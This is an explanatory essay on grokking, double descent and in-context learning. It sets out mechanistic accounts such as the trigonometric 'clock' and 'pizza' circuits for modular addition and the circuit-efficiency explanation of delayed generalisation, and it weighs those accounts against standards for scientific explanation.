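# Grokking, Double Descent and In-Context Learning: What Mechanistic Explanations Added to the Names

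## When does a name become an explanation?

In grokking, a neural network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. In double descent, error on new data falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a network grows. In-context learning happens when a network gets better at a task by using material in the text a user supplies, with no change to the network itself. All three surprised researchers and were named before anyone had a well-tested account of what produces them. Researchers have since tied these behaviours to computations inside the network, to the course of training, or to a statistical breakdown of error. How much those accounts explain depends on what an explanation has to do beyond naming.

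### How a network learns

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers, using many adjustable values called parameters or weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into four components. The architecture is the arrangement of simple linear and nonlinear steps that turn an input into an output. The data are examples, typically inputs paired with the correct outputs. The objective, or loss, is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The learning rule specifies how the parameters change at each step of training.

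The usual rule is gradient descent. A computer works out, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, and the rule moves every parameter a small distance downhill:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

θ is the list of parameters, t is the step number, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which scales each step. Training repeats the update thousands or millions of times.

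A low loss on the training data proves little, because a network can store the answers. Researchers therefore measure performance on examples they held back, called test data (or validation data). A network generalises if it does well on these examples, and overfits if it does well only on its training data. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) illustrates this with the standard picture of dots on a chart, where a straight line misses some of the dots and a wiggly line passes through every one but fits new dots badly.

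Weight decay is a common defence against overfitting. It shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, so that in its simplest form the update becomes

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

with λ setting the strength of the decay. A parameter stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it outward. The parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, measures the overall size of θ, and weight decay pulls it down.

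Many networks choose among a fixed set of answers. For each possible answer the network produces a raw score, the logit, and a formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a network gives three possible answers scores, or logits, of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, which is 0.41 if the first answer is right. Doubling all three logits keeps the ranking the same but raises the first probability to 87% and cuts the loss to 0.14. A network that already gets every training example right can therefore keep lowering its loss just by making its scores larger, so training does not automatically stop at that point.

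Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols, and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query", and it computes a "key" and a "value" for that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to mix the values and adds the result to the vector at the current position. One head might fetch information from the previous token, and another from the subject of the sentence. Small networks between the attention layers process each position separately. At the end, the transformer produces one logit for every token that could come next.

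### Three labels

Double descent is the oldest of the names. In textbook statistics, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. It first falls, because the model can express more of the real pattern, and then rises, because the model starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured test error beyond the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit the training data exactly. They used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a simple network with a fixed first layer and N adjustable features. Test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and then dropped below the lowest point of the U. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that others had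 seen such curves before, but the label comes from the 2018 paper.

The term in-context learning comes from the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020). They kept the model's 175 billion parameters fixed after training and varied only the prompt, the text it was given. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit. On a toy task, removing stray symbols from a word, accuracy also rose with the number of examples, more steeply in larger models. These plots look like learning curves, even though the parameters did not change.

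According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident, when a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop training a small transformer on arithmetic. The network had long since memorised its training examples, but now it could answer unseen ones too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, took the word from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who used it for an understanding so complete that the observer merges with the thing observed. Their best-known curve is for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do on a clock. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations, with each number represented as an unrelated symbol. It reached near-perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely moved for 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near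 the millionth.

### From label to mechanism

A label names an observed pattern but leaves open what produces it. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues keep their terms "agnostic" on the basic question of whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. A year later, Xie, Liang and colleagues still called it "unclear what enables in-context learning" in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

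A name becomes a problem when people use it as an explanation. Molière mocked a physician who explained a sleeping drug by its "dormitive potency". Yudkowsky (2007), in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, uses that joke to describe pseudo-explanations, which stop curiosity without changing what anybody expects to observe and have no moving parts. He criticizes the word "emergence" on the same grounds in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, and suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether anything is lost. The same test works on labels such as "in-context learning". A reader of "GPT-3 translated the word by in-context learning" learns that the parameters stayed fixed and the prompt mattered, but not which prompts will fail.

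Describing the curve is more useful than naming it, and a good description can be quantitative. On one of their tasks, when the training set held 25 to 30% of all the equations, Power and colleagues found that removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Anyone can use that rule to plan a training run without knowing why it holds. But descriptions depend on the choice of axes. The jump in grokking looks more dramatic on a plot of accuracy than on a plot of loss. According to MIT Technology Review, the statistician Alicia Curth and her colleagues went further with double descent, arguing that the second descent appears because researchers measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters, and that a better measure might restore the textbook curve.

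Belkin and colleagues plotted the norm of their fitted coefficients beside the test error, and both peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell. A match like this does little to establish the cause on its own, because the norm might drive the error or something else might drive both.

A mechanism is an account of the parts and steps that produce the pattern, specific enough to be proved wrong. Belkin and colleagues offered the beginnings of one in the same paper that coined "double descent". They proposed that a larger model contains more functions that fit the training data exactly, including smoother ones with smaller coefficients, and that a fitting procedure that picks the smallest-norm function will choose one of these. This can be tested, since a procedure with no preference for small norms should lose the benefit of a larger model.

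### Five tests

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) examined several philosophical theories of explanation to find standards for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks. They say a valid explanation must trace a step-by-step causal chain and yield testable predictions, and that the virtues of an explanation include precision and reach beyond the original problem. For grokking, double descent and in-context learning, such standards amount to five questions.

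1. Does the account fit what researchers already knew?
2. Does it make advance predictions, meaning results that someone derived from it before running the experiment that tests them?
3. Does it support interventions, deliberate changes to a network or its training that test whether the proposed cause is the real one?
4. Does it give numbers, such as the step at which accuracy will rise or the height of a peak?
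5. Does it transfer to other networks, tasks and sizes?

Philosophers have long argued over how much more support a theory gets from predicting data than from accommodating them. A hypothesis accommodates data if somebody built it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without such tailoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation has an advantage too. In deep learning, though, the case for asking for predictions seems strong, even routine, because explanations can overfit just as networks can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare an explanation's success on known data to a network's score on its training set, and its success on later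 data to the network's score on a test set.

Interventions can separate causes that usually occur together. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data their network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. To test whether this was because small weights suit arithmetic, they also tried pulling the parameters towards their random starting values instead of towards zero. This helped too, though somewhat less, and they concluded that the suitability of small weights explains only part of the effect. The comparison narrowed the possible explanations, although they had not yet found a mechanism.

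Requiring an explanation to predict numbers makes it easier to prove wrong. Suppose one account of grokking allows the jump to come anywhere in the next million steps, and another places it between steps 90,000 and 110,000. If each account assigns equal probability to every step in its range and the jump comes at step 100,000, the second gave that outcome fifty times the probability. A jump at step 300,000 would have refuted the second account but not the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this quality precision and define it as the expected log-probability of the data if the explanation is true.

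### Prime numbers explain everything

The first test is weak because a theory can pass it and still deserve no belief. Jeffares and van der Schaar deliberately built such a theory. They took a standard example of grokking and a standard example of double descent, rounded every parameter in the networks to a whole number, and counted the primes. In both cases the count, averaged over ten runs, closely tracked test performance, even though computing it didn't require the test answers. They even supplied a story in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data might lead optimisation to favour prime-valued weights.

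Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a parameter has to reach about 1.5 in size before it can round to a prime. In the grokking network, nearly all the parameters start close to zero and grow only later in training, around the time that test accuracy rises. In double descent, the size of the parameters matters again, and the total number of parameters also grows along the horizontal axis. Prime numbers have nothing to do with either phenomenon. The magnitude of the parameters is a confounder that affects both the number of parameters that round to a prime and, possibly, performance. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that an explanation in terms of magnitude might not be worth much either, and that seems right until somebody explains why magnitude should affect generalisation.

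What makes the example uncomfortable is how much the prime theory gets right. It fits two separate phenomena with one quantity, and scientists normally admire that kind of unification. It produces a number at every step. It fails once someone tries to use it. The obvious intervention, penalising prime-valued parameters during training, is what its inventors call "a methodological dead end". The theory also comes apart under small edits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of

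log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k measures the explanation's complexity, so that no small change improves the balance between fit and simplicity. Replace "is prime" with "is larger than 1.5" and the prime theory becomes simpler, probably with no loss of fit. Nothing held the primes in place.

This kind of mistake is more likely with networks because they are so easy to measure. Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, along with any statistic computed from them. This helps experimenters, but it also means that anyone who searches long enough will find some statistic whose curve bends where the test curve does.

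A proposed mechanism can also pass the first test and still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and gave contradictory accounts of the network's inner workings. Both accounts looked valid, so fit was not enough to choose between them.

### Narrow and broad explanations

Jeffares and van der Schaar, who doubt that grokking or double descent matters much in practice, place explanations on a scale from narrow ad hoc hypotheses to broad explanatory theories. A narrow ad hoc hypothesis, such as the prime theory, is tailored to a single odd result and has no reliable consequences elsewhere. The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who objected to changes that only make a theory agree with an awkward observation. A broad explanatory theory concerns general features of learning, and researchers can use an odd result to correct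 it.

Jeffares and van der Schaar's example of the second kind is the bias-variance trade-off, the principle behind the textbook U-shaped test error curve. It advises practitioners to stop enlarging a model once test error starts to rise. If double descent is real, that advice can be wrong, because test error may peak and then fall to a second, lower minimum. Working out when the principle holds would help even people who have never seen a double descent curve in their own work. Jeffares and van der Schaar concede that placing an explanation on the scale involves judgment, and that nobody can be sure in advance which theories will prove useful. They reply that a noisy estimate of usefulness is still better than a random one.

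Their scale measures usefulness, not truth. An account of one small network's arithmetic might be correct in every detail and hold up under every intervention, yet apply to nothing else. It would be unfair to group such an account with the prime numbers, since the mechanism it describes is real. Whether an account transfers therefore needs to be tested separately.

Given a network's parameters and an input, a computer can calculate every activation, the output, the loss and the gradient, and so the exact change in every parameter at the next step. No experiment will ever contradict this account. Jeffares and van der Schaar call it a perfect explanation "in some sense", and it does exactly predict grokking, double descent and anything else a network may do, but it teaches us almost nothing. Simon and colleagues make a similar point with a map at the full resolution of the world, which would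 be as large as the world and of little use. Getting predictions from the full record also takes as much computation as the experiment, because the only way to get them is to carry out the training. Someone who has the complete record of one network that grokked after 100,000 steps still has to train a second network to find out when it will grok.

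## What does a network compute after it has grokked?

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a small transformer computes once it has grokked addition. The network has more than 200,000 parameters, but its computation can be written in a few lines of school trigonometry.

### The standard experiment

The task is addition modulo a prime p. Nanda and colleagues chose p = 113, so the addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. They trained the network on 30% of the table and tested it on the rest. Each input has the form "a b =", and at the equals sign the network produces one logit for each of the 113 possible answers. As in the original grokking experiments, the network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, each with its own trainable list of 128 values, called an embedding.

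The transformer has a single layer. Four attention heads bring information about a and b to the equals sign, and 512 neurons then process it. Each neuron applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training used strong weight decay and ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with one parameter update per epoch.

Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. The same thing happened with other random starting points, primes and small architectures.

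### Adding by turning

The network places the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle. For a frequency k, a whole number from 1 to (p − 1)/2, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of that angle. When k = 1, the numbers are in order around the circle, as on a clock face, and for larger k, consecutive numbers sit k places apart.

Write w for 2πk/p. The attention heads and neurons combine the two inputs using the identities for the sum of two angles:

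cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

An angle that passes a full turn comes back to the start, which is exactly the wrapping that modular addition needs. The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The network adds up such scores over a few frequencies, each with a weight αₖ:

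logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, which wraps around to 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Together they make 411.4 degrees, a full turn plus 51.4, and 51.4 degrees is where the number 1 sits. With every αₖ set to 1, the scores are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
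| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 1, scores only about 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers, 0 and 2, and softmax would give it a probability of only 31%. The other frequencies put different numbers next to 1, so a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. Using all three frequencies widens the lead to 3.5 and raises the probability to about 85%. Larger weights αₖ would raise it further.

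At p = 113 the numbers are so close together on the circle that a single frequency scores the right answer only about 0.0015 higher than the nearest wrong ones. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five carried equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2, though some other wrong answers would score closer to 5.

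### Evidence inside the network

Nanda and colleagues looked for this algorithm with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. In the embeddings, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them. A cosine and a sine at each of these five frequencies reproduced the weights from the neurons to the logits with an error below 0.55% of the weights' overall size.

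The activations matched too. Along each of the ten directions given by the output weights, the neurons' activity followed the cosine or sine of w(a + b), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well described by waves of a single frequency. A formula with five fitted coefficients accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, of which there are about 1.4 million, one for each combination of a, b and c.

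A good fit could still be a coincidence, as the prime-number theory showed. Nanda and colleagues therefore ran ablations, interventions that delete or replace part of a computation. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. That reduction has no practical value because the loss was already close to zero, but it suggests that the part of the logits the formula misses is noise and not a second method of adding. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

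### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to study the long period when the test curve is flat. They defined two progress measures, which track the circuit's growth before it shows up in accuracy. The restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the key frequencies in the logits. The excluded loss is its loss on the training data when they remove those frequencies, which shows roughly how well the network could do from memory.

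Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorises. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the key frequencies contribute little. The circuit forms between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Training loss and test loss hardly move, but restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises. The rise in excluded loss means the network depends more and more on the circuit, even for sums it had already memorised. In the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removes the memorised part, the parameter norm drops sharply, and test loss finally falls.

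The visible jump comes after the network has built most of the circuit. On an unseen pair of numbers, the memorising part still produces logits unrelated to the sum, and these can outweigh the circuit's output until they shrink. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual beneath the apparent jump. That seems right for circuit formation, but less so for the cleanup, when test loss and parameter norm both change quickly.

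Later experiments found hidden progress using other methods. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks without attention on addition modulo 97, then replaced each neuron's weights with a clean wave of the same frequency and phase (starting position). Networks that had only just memorised the training data scored near zero on unseen sums, but their cleaned-up copies did substantially better. Networks trained with 30% of their labels wrong never generalised and ended at 0.40% accuracy, while their copies reached 95.8%. Swaroop supplied the clean waves, but the frequencies and phases came from the networks, which had the right ones but could not use them. The original weights were closer to square waves than to the smooth waves of Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

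Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, studied the neurons separately from the output weights that read them. They trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31, using an update rule that keeps parameters moving even when the loss is flat. Over a preset stretch of training, each network's training loss varied by less than 8%, while its accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. At various points, they also fitted new output weights to the neurons, using only the training pairs. With these weights, accuracy on unseen sums reached 90% more than 3,000 updates earlier than with the network's own output weights, so the neurons were already useful well before the network itself answered accurately.

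Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the transition will come. They needed the key frequencies to calculate both progress measures, and they got those frequencies from the network after it was trained.

### Clock and pizza

The identities for adding angles multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained some transformers on addition modulo 59 with ordinary attention and others with the same fixed attention weight for every position, so that attention could not do this multiplication. Both kinds could add perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues called the angle-adding method the clock. In the networks with fixed attention, they found a different method, which they called the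 pizza.

A pizza network takes the midpoint between the points for a and b:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the pizza a midpoint falls in. The midpoint gives half the angle of the sum. To double it, the network can use absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons are enough for an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for candidate c becomes

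|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are, and the second is the clock's score. For 3 and 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the first factor equals 0.62, which cuts the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 0.23. If a and b sit on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the score is close to zero.

The pizza account therefore predicts errors when a and b are opposite on a circle, and Zhong and colleagues found them. When they kept only one circle of a fixed-attention network, it got 32.8% of all sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b. Keeping three circles raised accuracy to 91.4%, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the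 fixed-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues could also switch between the methods by varying the mix of fixed and ordinary attention. The change from pizza to clock was sharp, and wider networks needed more ordinary attention to make it. But many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

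In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that a clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They studied 703 trained networks, as well as a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at the shape that each group's inputs traced out. In both released networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the shape was the pizza's disc. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus (the surface of a ring) instead.

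Zhong and colleagues proposed a score called distance irrelevance, which is high when the logit of the right answer does not depend on a − b. Their clock network scored 0.85 and their pizza network 0.17. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports scores between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks trained on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules, all closer to the clock's score than the pizza's. But those networks had separate input weights for the two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks fed the two embeddings side by side depend little on a − b because of the torus, so a high score does not establish that a network is a clock.

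At the level of single neurons there is less to argue about. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, showed how many unreliable neurons make one reliable sum. Each neuron responds to its inputs with a wave of phase φ and passes on a wave of phase 2φ. The algebra is shortest if the neuron squares its input, as in most of their theory:

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² contains the term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)

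Multiplying that term by the output wave cos(wc + 2φ) gives ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), the score the network needs, plus a leftover that depends on φ. The phases of neurons with the same frequency spread evenly around the circle, so the leftovers cancel when the network adds the neurons up. Squaring also creates false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, but these are only half as high as the true one. He and colleagues also proved that, within each neuron, the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the rest, so the random starting values determine which frequencies the neurons end up using.

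### One algorithm for every group?

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone according to a few rules. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, in which the order of combination matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the trigonometric algorithm to any finite group. Mathematicians can represent each element a by a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the earlier formula.

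In a network trained on S₅, two such representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the more important one from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Chughtai and colleagues found the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, and the progress measures worked on S₅ as well. But 50 networks that differed only in their random starting point learned different representations, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues therefore concluded that the family of circuits is universal but the particular circuit varies between networks.

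In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on S₅ and S₆ and described another algorithm, based on cosets. Cosets are the equal-sized blocks that a smaller group divides a larger one into, such as the even and odd numbers in addition modulo 12.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits are all versions of one scheme, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only 8 is in both cosets.

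A prime has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues replaced cosets with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that sit close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the example with p = 7, a wave centred on the answer 1 is positive on 0, 1 and 2 at frequency 1, on 1, 4 and 5 at frequency 2, and on 1, 3 and 6 at frequency 3, so only 1 belongs to all three sets.

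This scheme says little about how the weights produce the waves, which is why it can cover both clocks and pizzas. It is also harder to refute than either. Its riskiest part is a number. Suppose a network modulo n picks m frequencies at random, with

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than δm. For n = 113, six frequencies are enough for a lead above 0.6 with 95% probability. The required number grows only logarithmically with n, and McCracken and colleagues found the same growth in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, for prime and composite n. The exception, which they can't explain, is networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding. These use about n/2 frequencies, and adding either a second layer or an embedding reduces this to a handful.

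### Multiplication in the right order

The harder test is whether the mechanism transfers to another operation, and at first it seemed not to. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on several operations modulo 97. The models grokked multiplication, but their embeddings used all frequencies about equally, without the sparse peaks seen in addition.

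*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traced the disorder to the sequence in which researchers had listed the numbers. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and a version of this works modulo a prime. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except zero. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent of 3 that produces it, so 3 has logarithm 1 and 5 has logarithm 5. Multiplying 3 by 5 then means adding their logarithms to get 6 and looking up the sixth power, which is 1. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 15 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7.

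Nguyen copied the set-up of Nanda and colleagues but trained the transformer to multiply modulo 113. It grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, much as the addition network had. With the numbers in their usual order, the Fourier transform of the embeddings was flat. When Nguyen reordered them by discrete logarithm, four peaks appeared. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete concentration, increased from 0.07 to 0.58. The number of neurons tuned to a single frequency rose from 0 to 496 out of 512.

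The pattern held for ten primes and for about 80% of random starting points at p = 113. Nguyen measured spectra and neuron tuning but ran no ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues, so the evidence for causation is weaker. The result still supports earlier work, because the nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a finite group under multiplication, and the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues published in 2023 already implied waves in the discrete logarithm. Furuta and colleagues had measured their spectra correctly but ordered the numbers in a way that hid the structure.

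### Why the circuit wins late

The circuit explains how a network can answer sums it has never seen, but not why training should build it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that waves can represent modular addition without training having to find them. It is even less clear why a network would build the circuit after memorising its training data, when it already gets every training example right. Nanda and colleagues point to weight decay, because the circuit solves the task with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, and their networks did not grok without some pressure of this kind. On this account, the delay comes from competition between the two solutions.

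Knowing which solution a network will learn does not tell us how long it will take to learn it. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, worked out before training which small part of the embedding space a network needs for a given group task. For modular addition, it consists of cosines and sines. Twenty networks trained on S₅ had all memorised their data by step 390, but they grokked anywhere between steps 27,600 and 160,500, with a median of 64,050. When they confined the embeddings to the right subspace from the start, the median fell to 150.

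## Which new behaviours did the circuit-efficiency account predict?

If a memorising solution and a general solution compete inside a network, the competition should have effects other than the delayed generalisation it was proposed to explain. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, predicted several such effects and then tested for them. Two of the predictions were that a network could lose an ability it had already grokked and that a network could grok only partway. As far as they knew, nobody had reported either behaviour before.

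### Larger logits from the same norm

The circuit-efficiency account has three ingredients. First, a memorising circuit and a general circuit can both fit the training data, but only the general one, such as the trigonometric circuit for modular addition, also succeeds on new data. Second, the general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces larger logits from the same parameter norm. Third, training builds the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one.

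Efficiency matters because training pulls the parameters in two directions. With weight decay written as a penalty, the total loss is

L = L(data) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm and λ the strength of the decay. Once the network fits its training data, larger logits still lower the first term, but they usually take larger parameters, which raise the second. If one circuit gets the same logits from a smaller norm, gradient descent can reduce the total by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other.

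Together, the three ingredients would explain the phases that Nanda and colleagues observed: memorisation comes first because it is learned quickly, and the more efficient circuit then gradually replaces it.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with no real circuits in it. They used two fixed lookup tables. Both give the right answers on the training data, but on the test data the general table is right and the memorising table is confidently wrong. The output is a weighted sum:

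logits = w(G) × general table + w(M) × memorising table

Training can change only the two weights. Each weight is the product of two factors, and the first factor starts at zero. The gradient on the first factor is proportional to the second, so a table's weight grows slowly if its second factor is small. Varma and colleagues also gave each table a norm, which sets how strongly weight decay penalises it.

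| Simulation | Norm of general table | Norm of memorising table | Second factor at the start (general, memorising) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss falls long after training loss |
| General table less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | Test loss falls along with training loss |

In the first simulation, the general table gained little weight before about step 2,500. It then replaced most of the memorising table, and the total norm fell.

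How completely one table replaces the other depends on how the penalty grows with the weight. In the simulation, a table with norm P and weight w contributes a norm of w^(1/κ) P, where κ is a fixed number. Varma and colleagues proved that if κ is below 2, both tables keep some weight at the lowest loss, in proportion to

P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

They set κ to 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so a table with half the norm ends up with eight times the weight. If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient table takes all the weight.

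The simulation shows that the three ingredients can produce grokking, but not that real networks have them, because Varma and colleagues built all three into it.

### The critical dataset size

A general circuit should be more efficient than a memorising one because its norm doesn't have to grow with the training set. When an example is added to data that a network has already fitted, the network needs extra norm only if it doesn't already predict the new answer. A circuit that applies the right rule always predicts it, but a memorising circuit almost never does.

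An invented example makes the consequence easier to see. Say that memorising costs 0.04 units of squared norm per example, and that the general rule costs a flat 60 units for logits of the same size. With D training examples, the two penalties are equal when

(λ/2) × 0.04 × D = (λ/2) × 60

which gives D = 1,500. With 1,000 examples, memorising costs 40 units and is the cheaper option. With 3,000 it costs 120, and the general rule wins. The real cost of memorising need not rise in a straight line, but as long as it keeps rising and the other stays flat, the two will cross if the task has enough possible examples. Varma and colleagues call the crossing point the critical dataset size.

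The strength of weight decay, λ, cancels from both sides of the equation, so stronger decay should not change the critical size, though it may speed up grokking.

A later theorem supports the idea that the solution with the smallest parameter norm is one that generalises. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) considered the smallest-norm parameter settings among those that put the right answer at least one logit ahead on every training example. For modular addition, and for any finite group in which the order of combination doesn't matter, they proved that even the worst of these settings approaches perfect accuracy on unseen pairs as the table grows. This holds for training on any fixed fraction of the table, however small, so the critical fraction must shrink towards zero in larger tables.

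The result depends on the task having a rule. Gu and colleagues also studied random Latin squares, tables in which every symbol appears once in each row and column but that otherwise have no pattern. They proved that no learner can reliably fill in the missing entries of a large one. In their experiments, 30 networks trained on shuffled versions of addition modulo 97 ended with a median test accuracy of 100%, while 24 networks trained on patternless tables all ended below 0.14%. The theorem about the most efficient solutions, however, does not guarantee that training will reach them.

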